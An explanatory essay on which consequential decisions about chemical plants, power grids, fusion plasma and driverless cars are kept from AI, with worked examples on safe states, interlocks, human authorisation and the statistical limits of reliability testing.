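# Which consequential decisions should not be delegated to AI, and how layered safeguards protect physical systems

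## How AI systems act on physical equipment

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now help run chemical plants, power networks, vehicles and robots. Some only advise control-room operators, while others set valves and motors directly. People usually have time to correct a wrong output in an office, but in a plant it may open the wrong valve, and some such errors injure people or wreck equipment before anyone can undo them. Engineers guard against these errors with fixed safety rules, controllers separate from the AI, and human approval.

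### From sensor to actuator

Automatic equipment works in a loop. A sensor measures something, such as the temperature in a tank. A controller, usually a small industrial computer, compares the reading with the value the operators want (the setpoint) and calculates a command. An actuator, such as a motorised valve, carries out the command. The tank then warms or cools, the sensor registers the change, and the loop repeats.

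Many industrial controllers compute the command with a short formula known as proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control:

u = Kp·e + Ki·∫e dt + Kd·de/dt

Here u is the command, e is the gap between the reading and the setpoint, and the three K's are constants that an engineer tunes. As Plant Engineering's *Evolution of control systems with artificial intelligence* explains, the proportional term pushes towards the setpoint, the integral term closes the remaining gap, and the derivative term limits overshoot. Suppose a tank should stay at 60 °C and the sensor reads 63 °C. If the proportional constant is 2% of valve travel per degree, the proportional term alone opens the coolant valve a further 6%. Anyone with the three constants and the recent readings can calculate the command in advance.

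A large plant has many such loops, with layers of supervising computers above them. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies, including some from six other countries, describe these layers in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). This joint guidance covers operational technology, meaning the computers that monitor or control physical processes, and uses a standard scheme called the Purdue model. Sensors and actuators form level 0 and local controllers level 1. Level 2 holds the systems and screens through which operators supervise one process or line, level 3 covers the whole site, and levels 4 and 5 are the company's business networks. According to the guidance, machine learning (software that learns from data instead of following explicit programming) typically sits in levels 0 to 3,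 and language models in levels 4 and 5. A mistaken output at level 1 can go straight to a valve, whereas one in a business system normally has to get past people and other computers before it moves any equipment.

### Learned controllers and language models

A learned controller replaces the PID formula with a policy. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (National Academies, 2025) describes a policy as a map from the states a system observes to the control actions it takes. Engineers usually obtain one by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which the software receives a numerical reward for good results and a penalty for bad ones. Trial and error is unsuitable for a live plant, so the training happens in a simulator. Plant Engineering describes how the software can push the simulated process beyond its limits and learn from the penalty what to avoid. It can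 also learn from hundreds of simulated plants at once, each running faster than real time.

The behaviour learned by this method is stored in a large set of numerical weights, so nobody can read it off as they can from three PID constants. The behaviour also depends on the simulator. If the simulated plant lacks some fault or an unusual mixture of feedstock, the policy is first exposed to that condition in the real plant.

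Controllers trained by machine learning have run real equipment for several years. In January and February 2022, the Japanese automation company Yokogawa and the chemical company JSR had one run a distillation column for 35 days. IoT Mesh's *Erfolgreicher regulärer Einsatz der Yokogawa-KI-Steuerung bei ENEOS Materials* reports that experienced staff had previously worked the column's valves by hand because conventional automation could not handle the task. After a further trial of almost a year, the plant adopted the controller for regular use, reportedly using 40% less steam than under manual operation.

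Large language models learn patterns from text, and often from images, and generate a response to a written prompt. CISA notes that their developers usually build in some randomness, so the same question can produce different answers. In industry they mostly advise and plan. Honeywell's control-room assistant, on sale since April 2026, uses language models to analyse plant data and warn operators of trouble before an alarm sounds. In pilots at Chevron and TotalEnergies, the warnings came 5 to 10 minutes ahead on average, according to Automation World's *Honeywell Releases AI Industrial Operations Technology* (2026). BIC Magazine's *TotalEnergies pilots control room AI* reports an average of 12 minutes and five correctly forecast events at one of these sites, a coking unit at TotalEnergies' Port Arthur refinery in Texas. With so few events, and no count of false warnings in either account,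 it is hard to tell how far an operator should rely on the assistant.

AI is also used for planning, which is further removed from the direct control of equipment. Emerson (2026), another automation supplier, has connected language models to its refinery-planning software so that planners can draw up production plans and evaluate crude oil purchases using ordinary language. TechTarget's *Industrial AI agents are not autonomous equipment* similarly reports that current industrial agents mostly coordinate work and recommend actions, while conventional automation still controls the machines.

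The division between controllers and planners is less clear in robots and vehicles. Vision-language-action models take in camera images and a worded instruction and output movements, so they are both language models and learned controllers. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) trace the path in such machines from sensors through perception to an internal picture of the surroundings, then to a plan and finally to physical action. Information can be lost or change its meaning at each step, so they argue that a model's good test scores do not establish that the whole machine behaves correctly. They propose keeping such models as assistants and putting separately checkable components in charge of movement. This is a proposal for research and engineering, and vision-language-action models show that part of the field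 is going the other way.

### Three operating modes

The damage an AI system can do to physical equipment depends less on the type of model than one might expect. A language model with access to a valve can do more damage than a learned controller that only prints suggestions. Haufe's *Vom Assistenten zum autonomen Agenten*, which is about German power networks, distinguishes assistants from agents by whether the software can only read data or can also write it. The Fraunhofer institute IOSB-AST has presented an "AI agent" for grid control rooms that works as an assistant, because it has read-only access in its pilots.

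Access rights, together with the place of the human decision, give three operating modes.

**Some AI systems only give advice**, and people make any changes themselves. Evonik Oxeno, a German chemicals business, announced in November 2026 that it had brought AI models into live operation at Marl in Germany and Antwerp in Belgium. The models draw on more than a million pre-calculated simulations to recommend operating conditions within seconds, and operators review each recommendation before they adjust the plant. Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations* reports that daily steam use in one distillation process fell by 6% on average after operators received a model-based dashboard in late 2024. Because this figure compares steam use before and after the dashboard was introduced, other changes at the plant may account for some of the saving.

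**Action after approval.** The AI prepares an action but carries it out only after a person agrees. Public examples of this mode are less substantial. The clearest comes from Timo Lindfors of the IT supplier Advania, who describes how companies handle AI in the data networks that link production equipment. In ETN's *Tekoäly ei saa vielä päättää teollisuusverkoissa*, a Finnish trade report, he says that people first want the AI to explain what it intends to do, why, and with what risks. They then either make the change themselves or let the AI make it. Lindfors also wants the AI to present a plan for reversing the change beforehand, and he knows of no Finnish industrial network where AI makes changes without human approval. He names no plant, and he speaks for a supplier, but his description still shows that the person approving a change may have little to go on besides the AI's own explanation.

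Some AI systems **act alone**, sending commands to equipment without a human decision on each one. At the Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, several reinforcement-learning agents directly control the removal of acid gas, a process that uses a liquid called amine to wash hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide out of raw natural gas. Yokogawa (2025), which built the system for the oil company Aramco, trained the agents in a simulator of the plant and then introduced them in three phases. It reports that the plant uses 10% to 15% less amine and steam and about 5% less power, and that operators intervene much less often. These are the vendor's early figures from an ongoing evaluation. They measure efficiency and give little evidence of how the agents would behave in a rare emergency.

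According to Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant*, the plant's existing safety functions stayed fully intact when the agents took over. The agents act alone in the sense that nobody approves each command, but other equipment can still stop the process. The same mode of control is also used on much less hazardous equipment. Rockwell Automation (2026) describes software that chooses and sets the combination of compressors, condensers and evaporators in a frozen french fry producer's refrigeration systems, with a reported 17% gain in energy efficiency.

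A system can move from advising operators to controlling equipment with little change to its model. Evonik is already developing a way to send its models' results automatically to the plant's control system. On the Norwegian shelf, the oil company Aker BP plans three platforms with few or no people aboard, due to start production in 2027. Gerhard Koch of Siemens Energy, a supplier to the project, writes in POWER magazine that AI is to recommend actions there while operators keep final authority, but the long-term ambition is start-up at the press of one button. Moving from advice to control can leave less time to catch a mistake. CISA urges caution with AI that directly influences control, because problems can escalate before operators notice them.

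### Hazards, safe states and protection

Safety engineers define a hazard as a potential source of harm, such as a tank of flammable liquid or a robot arm moving at speed. The definition of harm that the National Academies adopt covers injury to people and damage to health, property or the environment. Risk combines how often harm occurs with how severe it is, so a rare reactor meltdown and a common car crash can both be serious risks. No system is free of risk, so engineers call a system safe when its risk falls below a level that society tolerates. That level differs between passenger and military aircraft, for example.

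A safe state is a condition of the equipment in which the hazard is absent or contained. A delivery robot may be in a safe state when it stands still, and a chemical process when its feed is stopped. Some machines cannot reach a safe state immediately. An aircraft in flight, for example, has to keep working until it lands.

Ordinary control runs continuously and holds the process near its setpoint, taking output and cost into account. Protection acts only when a measurement crosses a limit, and then it drives the equipment to a safe state regardless of what the ordinary controller commands. The National Academies therefore list a nuclear plant's control system and emergency shutdown system separately. At Fadhili, the AI agents took over ordinary control, and the older protective functions stayed in place. These include interlocks, which are devices that block or force an action under a set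 condition.

Protective devices act only when something goes wrong, so their faults can stay hidden. A fault in ordinary control soon causes a drifting temperature or a spoiled batch, but a shut-off valve that has stuck open looks the same as a working one until it has to close. Engineers therefore rate a protective device by its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it does not work when needed.

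The probability of failure on demand depends on how often the device is tested as well as on the device itself. Suppose a shut-off valve sticks once in 50 years on average, and technicians test it every year and repair it if necessary. A fault then goes unnoticed for about half a year on average, so the chance that the valve is stuck on a given day is roughly 1/50 × 1/2, or 0.01. If the valve is needed once every ten years, it will fail in a real emergency about once in 1,000 years. If technicians test it only every five years, the probability of failure on demand rises to about 0.05, and the valve will fail about once in 200 years.

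### The reactor example

One example will serve throughout. It is an invention, for illustration only, and its numbers describe no real plant.

An AI sets the feed and coolant of a chemical reactor. The reaction gives off heat, so more feed means more product but also a hotter vessel. The temperature must stay below 180 °C. It can rise by at most 0.4 °C a second, and emergency cooling takes 30 seconds to work, so the temperature can climb another 12 °C before the cooling has any effect. If emergency cooling starts when the reactor is at 175 °C and heating at the maximum rate, the temperature will reach 187 °C.

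Besides the AI, the plant has four means of preventing or limiting an accident:

- an external controller, separate from the AI, that starts emergency cooling;
- a hard-wired trip, an electrical circuit that stops the feed without going through the AI's software;
- a relief valve, which opens under excess pressure and lets material out before the vessel bursts;
- an operator in the control room.

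Suppose the AI chooses to raise the reactor's feed. It explains clearly and confidently that the coolant is colder and the feedstock less reactive than usual, and that the reactor has spare capacity. Who or what may decide to raise the feed, and what would show that the decision is sound?

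## What it means to delegate a decision, and what makes one consequential

In the reactor example, the AI chooses to raise the feed. Before the valve moves, someone or something must read the sensors, suggest the change, choose it over the alternatives, approve it and send the command. Someone may also be able to stop the change. A plant can give an AI some of these steps and keep the rest, so "delegating the decision" can mean very different arrangements.

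### The steps of a decision

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers designers a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. It distinguishes four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. It also uses a ten-level scale of automation that Sheridan had developed with William Verplank. At level 1 the computer gives no help, and at level 4 it suggests one action. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if a person approves, while at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to object and then acts. At level 10 it decides and acts without regard to the person.

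Level 5 requires the operator's authorisation, while level 6 only allows a veto. So if the operator has left the room, the feed stays where it is at level 5 and rises at level 6, though the two levels may look almost the same on the operator's screen. For physical equipment it therefore helps to divide a decision into six steps.

| Step | Reactor example | What an AI gains with this step |
|---|---|---|
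| Gathering information | Reading temperatures and feedstock data | Influence over what the operators know |
| Proposing | Suggesting 5% more feed | Influence over which options they consider |
| Choosing | Settling on 5% rather than 2% or no change | The selection, but no power to carry it out |
| Authorising | Approving the 5% increase | The power to let the action go ahead |
| Executing | Moving the feed valve | Control over details such as speed |
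| Vetoing | Blocking the increase | The power to stop an action, but not to start one |

A decision is fully delegated when the AI's choice takes effect without a further decision by a person. An AI that handles only the first two steps can still shape the result, because an operator who sees only its summary may approve an action that the raw readings would have ruled out. A machine veto carries much less power. For example, the reactor's external controller can start emergency cooling but cannot raise the feed.

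*Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) lists five possible responses to a proposed action: authorise it, modify it, block it, switch to a fallback or escalate to a person. The paper, whose author heads a company in this field, calls the whole step runtime authorisation, although a program can perform most of it.

EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* reports the complaint, discussed by the engineer David Kaber, that levels of automation do not identify who is responsible for the outcome. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study complex process control, object that such models have been of little use in predicting performance in that field and may not describe how operators behave. Parasuraman and his co-authors themselves stressed that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. The scale is a good way to record whether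 a person or the AI handles each step, but it does not predict how well a plant's operators and its AI will work together.

### Does every machine decision count as delegated?

In *When Should Machines Make Decisions?* (Conn, 2017), Harvard psychologist Joshua Greene doubts that an AI could make a decision that no human had in some sense delegated to it. He reasons that people build AI systems and choose to use them, so every machine decision can be traced back to a human one. If that is all delegation means, a rule that people must choose what to delegate seems impossible to break.

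Greene takes the rule to mean that people should consciously decide which decisions the machine makes. In his example, the operator of a legged robot has accepted that the robot will choose where each foot lands, as long as it obeys higher-level commands. That one decision covers a whole class of actions, within which the robot makes thousands of decisions about particular steps.

Likewise, an engineer who connects the AI to the reactor's feed valve accepts feed changes in general, but has not considered today's change with today's feedstock. Authorisation requires a person to consider that particular change before it happens. People may not make even the general decision. If a technician gives a language model access to the valves for a test and nobody withdraws that access afterwards, the model can raise the feed although nobody decided that it should run the reactor.

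Greene also worries about flexible systems, asking "how do you delegate anything without delegating everything?" A manager who tells an employee to solve a problem does not add that the employee must not break the law or spend all the company's money, because the employee understands these limits. An AI may not understand them. Engineers can write down many of the limits for narrow equipment. For example, the reactor's AI can change only feed and coolant, and engineers can restrict each to a fixed range. Azarakhsh Jalalvand, who worked on an earlier AI for fusion plasma, described a similar method in Freethink's *AI solves huge problem holding back fusion power*, in which the researchers specify the goal, what to avoid and "the knobs it can turn". This method works less well for a general-purpose robot, which can use the same arm movements to stack boxes or to block a fire exit.

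Roman Yampolskiy, an AI researcher at the University of Louisville, told Conn that people want to intervene only where a machine's decisions diverge from their own, and that working out where they diverge is an unsolved problem. A plant's engineers therefore need to choose which decisions to reserve for people by features they can assess beforehand, because they cannot simply pick out the ones the AI will get wrong.

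### Five features of a consequential decision

**Severity** is the worst harm an error could plausibly cause. A wrong feed setting might spoil a batch or burst the vessel, and the burst determines the severity.

**Reversibility** depends on whether the harm can be undone, as well as the command. An operator can close an open valve within seconds, but that does not bring back the toxic gas that has already escaped.

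**Time left to correct an error** is the time between the wrong command and the last moment a correction would still work. Suppose the reactor is at 150 °C when a bad command makes it heat at the maximum rate of 0.4 °C a second. It will reach 180 °C after 75 seconds. Emergency cooling takes 30 seconds to work, which leaves 45 seconds to notice the problem, understand it and respond. If the reactor starts at 168 °C, no time is left.

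These three features determine whether a decision is consequential, meaning that an error could cause serious harm that nobody can undo in time. The other two help determine whether a machine should make the decision.

**Distance from tested conditions** matters because good results in familiar conditions are weak evidence of good results in unfamiliar ones. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* draws on research from 1999 and 2001 to recommend full automation for rigid tasks with a low probability of failure, and to advise against high levels of automation in changing environments with many outside constraints. Current AI handles far more variety than the automation of that time, but its behaviour is still much harder to predict outside the tested range than inside it.

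A **contestable value judgement** is one where well-informed people could agree on the facts and still disagree about what to do. Deciding which neighbourhood should lose electricity first involves such a judgement, while the temperature at which a vessel bursts is a question of fact.

Adding the five features up into a score would be a mistake, because they do not all support the same conclusion about whether to delegate. For example, a short time to correct an error makes a decision more consequential but also makes human approval less practical.

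### Why probability alone does not suffice

A low estimated chance of error is not enough reason to let an AI decide, because estimates for rare disasters are hard to check. Suppose one kind of decision has a 1 in 100 chance of spoiling a batch worth $10,000, and another has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of causing a $100 million explosion. The expected loss is $100 in both cases. But the plant's engineers will see spoiled batches regularly and can correct their estimate, while they may see no explosion for decades, even if the real chance is a hundred times higher than they think.

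Testing can rarely close this gap. To show with 95% confidence that an error rate is below 1 in 1,000,000, engineers need about three million independent, error-free trials. At 100 decisions a day, that takes 82 years, and the result holds only if the plant and the AI stay the same throughout. A system that fails less often can also fail more severely. According to a NASA presentation, a higher degree of automation brings greater benefits when it works and greater problems when it fails.

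The probability that an AI model attaches to its own choice is weaker evidence still. Or gives the example of a warehouse robot that proposes to drive down an aisle at 1.2 metres a second. Its stopping distance is the distance it covers before it reacts, plus the braking distance, plus a safety margin:

1.2 × 0.25 + 1.2² / (2 × 1.6) + 0.2 = 0.95 metres

Here the robot takes 0.25 seconds to react, brakes at 1.6 metres per second squared and has a margin of 0.2 metres. If a pallet hides part of the aisle and the robot can confirm only 0.8 metres of free space, it should not drive at that speed, however high the model's confidence. The model's map may be outdated, in which case high confidence only shows that the action suits the map.

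Even with an accurate probability, a decision still requires a value judgement. A grid operator who knows how likely a blackout is, for example, still has to decide who should bear the risk.

### The features applied to hard cases

An airbag has a few hundredths of a second to inflate, so no driver could authorise it in time. Failing to inflate can kill someone, and inflating unnecessarily can injure someone, so the consequences of the decision can be severe and irreversible. Automatic inflation is still reasonable because manufacturers can crash-test the trigger, and people decide how to balance the two risks when they set the threshold.

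Automatic emergency braking has slightly more time to act than an airbag, but it works in a far more varied environment. A false alarm on a motorway can cause a rear-end collision. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) debates whether driver and machine should act together or take turns, and emergency braking is a brief case of taking turns. It suits a machine because the action is short and the driver can usually resume control, but it needs much more testing than an airbag because its surroundings vary so much.

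A public defibrillator shows why it helps to separate the steps. The device analyses the patient's heart rhythm and decides whether a shock is appropriate, which most bystanders cannot judge. In the common semi-automatic type, a rescuer then checks that nobody is touching the patient and presses the button. Fully automatic models deliver the shock themselves after a warning. The consequences of the decision are severe in both designs, but the semi-automatic type leaves the rescuer to make the one check that someone at the scene can make better than the device.

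An emergency reactor shutdown is also a good candidate for automation because the action is simple, engineers can test it, and delay may be disastrous. Control Global's *What is the proper role of automation* examines seven major accidents and attributes five of them to some degree of manual operation without automatic safety overrides. It blames one of the other two on operators who depended too much on automation and so failed to act. This is weak evidence for a general rate, since the sample is small and an advocate of automation classified the accidents, but it is a reminder that human control also has dangers.

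The decision to cut power to a district can be left to automation or made by people, depending on the time available. When a large power station fails, the grid's frequency can drop within seconds, and automatic relays have to disconnect some customers to keep power on for the rest. A cut planned for tomorrow evening leaves hours for discussion. In both cases, people can disagree about which district to cut, since some homes contain medical equipment and some areas may already have had earlier cuts. People can make that judgement in advance by setting the order in which the relays disconnect districts.

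Restarting after a trip is different because there is usually time to wait. The trip may have had a harmless cause, such as a faulty sensor, or a dangerous one, such as a blocked coolant pipe. Until someone finds the cause, the plant is in an unusual condition and a restart could bring the hazard back.

The risk of disabling an interlock is easy to underestimate because doing so may have no visible effect. The shut-off valve described earlier has a 0.01 probability of failure on demand, and the plant needs it once every ten years. In any one week, the chance of an emergency that the valve fails to stop is about 1 in 52,000. If someone disables the valve for that week, the chance rises to about 1 in 520. The process runs as before, so neither the operators nor the AI will notice that the risk is a hundred times higher.

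### Millisecond control of fusion plasma

A tokamak uses magnetic fields to hold plasma, an extremely hot, electrically charged gas. Disturbances in the plasma can grow within milliseconds. *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (Rothstein, Farre-Kaga, Butt and colleagues, 2025) describes PACMAN, a control framework tested on the DIII-D tokamak in San Diego. PACMAN collects and checks measurements, passes them to machine-learning models, turns the models' outputs into commands and sends these to the tokamak's lower-level controls.

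A focused human operator responds within seconds, as Andy Rothstein explains in gHale (2026), *AI Framework for Safely Controlling Fusion*, while PACMAN typically completes a cycle in about 20 milliseconds. One of its models predicts a tearing mode, an instability in the plasma, about 200 milliseconds ahead. Conventional controllers detect it only after it has started, according to Nuclear News' *PPPL develops framework for unifying tokamak ML control models* (2026). When the predicted probability passes 10%, PACMAN redirects the first of several microwave heaters to suppress the instability. Above 20% it redirects the second, and so on. A human operator would respond too late to prevent the instability.

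SciTechDaily's *Princeton AI Tames Fusion Plasma Hotter Than the Sun* says that humans still control the overall goals. Researchers set the targets, but they also choose which controllers run and set the minimum and maximum values for the commands. In one experiment, a reinforcement-learning model fully determined the heating commands, but fixed limits still applied. Cadena 3's *Una IA logra controlar plasma de fusión más rápido que los humanos* adds that physicists review the results after each experiment. PACMAN therefore chooses and executes individual commands, while people decide in advance what it may try to achieve and by what means.

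This is a convincing case for automatic control, but the conditions were favourable. DIII-D is a research machine that runs short experiments, so the team can study a failure and change the model before trying again. Operators of a fusion power station would have less freedom to learn from failures.

### Entering a safe state and leaving it

In most of these cases, moving to a safe state is a better candidate for automatic action than leaving one. The main reason is the difference in the cost of errors. Suppose an unnecessary shutdown of the reactor costs $200,000 and a missed one leads to a $100 million explosion. Let p be the probability that the danger is real. Shutting down has the lower expected cost when

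p > 200,000 / (200,000 + 100,000,000)

or about 0.2%. A simple device can therefore be right to stop the reactor on weak evidence, even if nearly all its alarms turn out to be false. A restart needs strong evidence in the other direction, since even a 1% chance that the danger remains would be too high.

The time available for each decision supports the same division between shutting down and restarting. A shutdown may have to begin within seconds, whereas a restart can normally wait while someone investigates, although production is lost in the meantime. Weakening a safeguard, for example by raising a trip limit or bypassing an interlock, also seldom needs to happen within seconds, and it makes later errors more dangerous. Restarting and weakening safeguards are therefore the stronger candidates for human authorisation.

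The asymmetry has limits. A shutdown can strain equipment, and a device that stops the plant too often gives operators a motive to bypass it. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, points out that interrupting a robot midway through an action may also create new risks. If it is holding a heavy part above a walkway, for example, it should neither let go nor stay there. Gill-Lakhowal recommends that engineers approve exit states for such situations beforehand and test the robot by withdrawing its authorisation at random points. The article also distinguishes safety from permission, since an action can be safe without being authorised.

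### Equipment with no easy safe state

During a flight, an aircraft's crew and automatic systems can only choose between ways of continuing. The Boeing 737 MAX's MCAS software was meant to protect the aircraft by pushing the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was pitched up too steeply, but lowering the nose is safe only if the reading is true. In 2018 and 2019, MCAS acted on false readings, and 346 people died in two crashes. By contrast, a false alarm that stops a chemical feed on the ground usually costs money. The asymmetry should apply to an automatic action only if its result is tolerable when the alarm is false.

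Switching off a hospital's power is dangerous, so the safe state is a continued supply. An emergency generator should therefore start automatically when the mains fail, and a needless start does little harm. If the generator cannot supply the whole building, somebody has to decide which departments lose power. Staff can set the priorities in advance, as with the districts on a power grid, and authorise any exceptions.

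PACMAN has a related difficulty because it defaults to doing nothing. If a controller lacks valid measurements, it sends no command. If two controllers issue conflicting commands, the framework sends neither and informs the operators. Rothstein and colleagues call their current treatment of conflicts naive and warn that doing nothing can sometimes be more dangerous than a bad action. They suggest that a future version could instead run a prepared sequence to shut the plasma down safely. For equipment of this kind, the useful distinction is between choices that preserve a margin of safety and choices that use it up, because doing nothing may use it up.

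### Sorting the reactor's decisions

The AI may read sensors, forecast temperatures and propose settings, since none of these moves equipment. It may also stop the feed and start emergency cooling. A needless stop reduces output, and the plant can investigate if stops become frequent. However, the AI should not be the only means of stopping the reactor, because it may fail to detect the danger.

**The AI may act within limits** when it adjusts feed and coolant during normal running. People set the range and maximum rate of change based on tested conditions. They might allow small feed increases only below 150 °C, where even the fastest heating leaves 45 seconds to respond. Coolant needs limits too, because if the reactor becomes too cold while the feed continues, unreacted material can build up and later release its heat all at once.

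A person must authorise a feed rate outside the tested range, a restart after a trip, a higher temperature limit or the disabling of any safeguard. A person must also authorise any change to the AI's own limits, because an AI that could widen them would in effect have no limits.

The AI's proposal to raise the feed could belong to the second or third group. A small increase with ordinary materials would fall within the AI's limits. But the AI proposed this increase because the coolant is unusually cold and the feedstock is less reactive. Both conditions make a build-up of unreacted material more likely, and both may be outside the range the engineers tested. Unless the engineers tested this combination, a person should decide.

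## Arguments for keeping some decisions from AI, and the objections

In the reactor example, people keep control of restarts, the temperature limit and any feed rate outside the tested range. An advocate of automation could object that the AI may already make these decisions better than the operators. Engineers and philosophers have given four main reasons for still leaving such decisions to people: missing evidence, irreversible harm, accountability and value judgements. These reasons support different conclusions, so a successful objection to one may not affect the others.

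### Lack of evidence

1. A system should make a consequential decision alone only if there is good evidence that it rarely makes a dangerous error.
2. Where an error could kill people, "rarely" means a very low rate.
3. Testing cannot establish such a low rate in a practical length of time.
4. No other evidence can take the place of testing.
5. So AI should not make these decisions alone until better evidence exists.

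Premise 3 depends on the calculation behind the earlier figure of three million trials for an error rate of 1 in 1,000,000. Suppose a system makes a dangerous error with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it completes n trials without an error is (1 − p)^n. For 95% confidence that the true rate is below p, testers need enough trials that a system with an error rate of p would pass by luck at most 5% of the time:

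(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). The numerator is about −3 and, when p is small, the denominator is about −p, so n is about 3/p. For p = 1 in 10,000, the exact answer is 29,956 trials, or about 30,000. If the system makes one error during the test, the requirement rises to about 47,000 trials.

Running 30,000 trials takes 300 days if the reactor's AI is adjusting the feed 100 times a day, but 7,500 years if it is deciding when to restart the plant after a trip, which happens four times a year. Frequent decisions are quicker to test, but they also give the AI more chances to make a mistake. At 100 decisions a day, an error rate of 1 in 10,000 means a dangerous error every 100 days. If the owners will accept only one such error a century, they need about 300 years of error-free running to show that the AI meets that limit, however often it decides.

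Testing takes far longer for aircraft. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that is allowed to fail with a probability of 1 in a billion during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, testers would wait 1.1 million years on average for one copy to fail. If they ran 10,000 copies at the same time, they would still wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

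The two NASA researchers also examined ways to shorten the wait. One is to extrapolate from how a program improves as programmers repair its faults. In one test program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to below 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, 23 repairs would be enough to meet the aviation target, but the program would have to run for about 340,000 years before the last of those faults appeared. Another is to have several teams write the same program and let the versions vote. This multiplies reliability only if the versions fail independently. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

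Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in 1993 by a different route. If an observer starts with no idea of a system's failure rate and watches it run for a year without failing, it has only about an even chance of running for another year without failing. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood writes that only relatively modest claims of reliability can be scientifically justified. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding class of software but warns that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

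Machine learning starts further from these targets than conventional software. A National Academies committee notes that a 5% error rate counts as excellent on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, whereas some critical subsystems need failure rates below 1 in a billion. The comparison is loose, since mislabeling one photograph is not a dangerous failure and a vehicle sees each object many times. But the gap is so large that the committee thinks statistical learning alone is very unlikely to close it.

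**Simulation** can provide many trials quickly. By Butler and Finelli's figures, if a system handled one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, the 1.1 million years of testing would shrink to about 1.3 years. They reply that few control systems are so slow, and that testers must also check whether each answer was right. A more serious problem is that the AI is neither trained nor tested on conditions missing from the simulator. Suppose one real decision in 1,000 involves such a condition, and the AI makes a dangerous error in one in ten of those cases. These cases alone would produce one dangerous error in 10,000 decisions, even if the AI had passed a billion simulated trials.

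**Formal proof** needs no trials, so it challenges premise 4. Engineers can prove that a short program always commands the feed valve to close when the temperature reading passes a limit. Large neural networks are much harder to analyse. A proof also covers only what its assumptions describe. If the sensor sticks at 150 °C, the proven program will leave the valve open while the reactor overheats. For now, proof works best for simple controllers, which is one reason to place such a controller outside the AI. Better methods may extend proof to more of the AI's own decisions.

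**Nobody has proved human operators safe to this standard either.** Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, a body of US state road-safety offices, said in the association's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people had expected driverless cars to be flawless while quietly accepting the human driving record. The objection is fair, and premise 1 should instead require good evidence that the AI is at least as safe as the arrangement it would replace.

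The revised premise is easier to meet where the human error rate is well known, as it is in driving. Nobody knows how often operators would wrongly restart this reactor, so there is no human error rate to compare against. Software also fails differently from people, because every copy of a program has the same faults, while operators tend to make different mistakes from one another.

### The driverless-car record

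Driverless taxis are the strongest case for delegation. They operate with no person at the wheel and make decisions that can kill people, and researchers can compare their crashes with those of human drivers. Most of the evidence concerns Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet.

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, studied crashes in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). Self-driving car companies had to report even minor scrapes, while human drivers leave about half of all crashes unreported. To make the counts comparable, the researchers read each crash description and included only crashes they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They counted 64 such crashes involving driverless Waymo cars over about 50 million miles, compared with about 200 expected at the human rate.

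Waymo publishes its own comparison, which covers a longer period and uses methods from peer-reviewed papers by its staff. The company adjusts the figures for human drivers to reflect the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

| | Teoh and colleagues | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Period | July 2021 to December 2024 | Up to June 2026 |
| Driverless miles | About 50 million | 271.3 million |
| Main comparison | Crashes a reasonable person would report to the police | Crashes with injuries or airbag deployment |
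| Result | 68% fewer than human drivers | 82% fewer injury crashes, 95% fewer with serious injury or death |
| Roads | No freeways | No freeways in the human benchmark |

The two comparisons show a difference in the same direction and of roughly the same size, but they are not fully independent, because both use Waymo's mileage figures. The results vary by city. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives a crash rate 76% below that of human drivers in Phoenix, but only 35% below in San Francisco and 4% above in Austin, where the sample was small.

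The comparison between robotaxis and human drivers has other limits. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out that 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen on freeways, and that robotaxis often drive empty, so a crash can injure fewer people. Waymo acknowledges that its cities have little snow and that it cannot adjust for the time of day. The human figures also include drunk and exhausted drivers, so we cannot tell from them how the cars compare with a sober professional driver.

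Road deaths are so rare that test driving would take years to show whether driverless cars are as safe as human drivers. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the 3/p calculation to the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and found that driverless cars would need to travel 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

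Waymo has now driven almost that far, 271.3 million miles, but its cars were involved in two fatal crashes over that distance. Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) lists the crashes, one in San Francisco and one in Arizona, and neither was apparently Waymo's fault. Both still count because human statistics include drivers who were not at fault. The resulting rate is about 0.7 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, but the 95% upper limit is about 2.3, roughly twice the death rate for human drivers. The evidence on injuries is much stronger because injury crashes are far more common.

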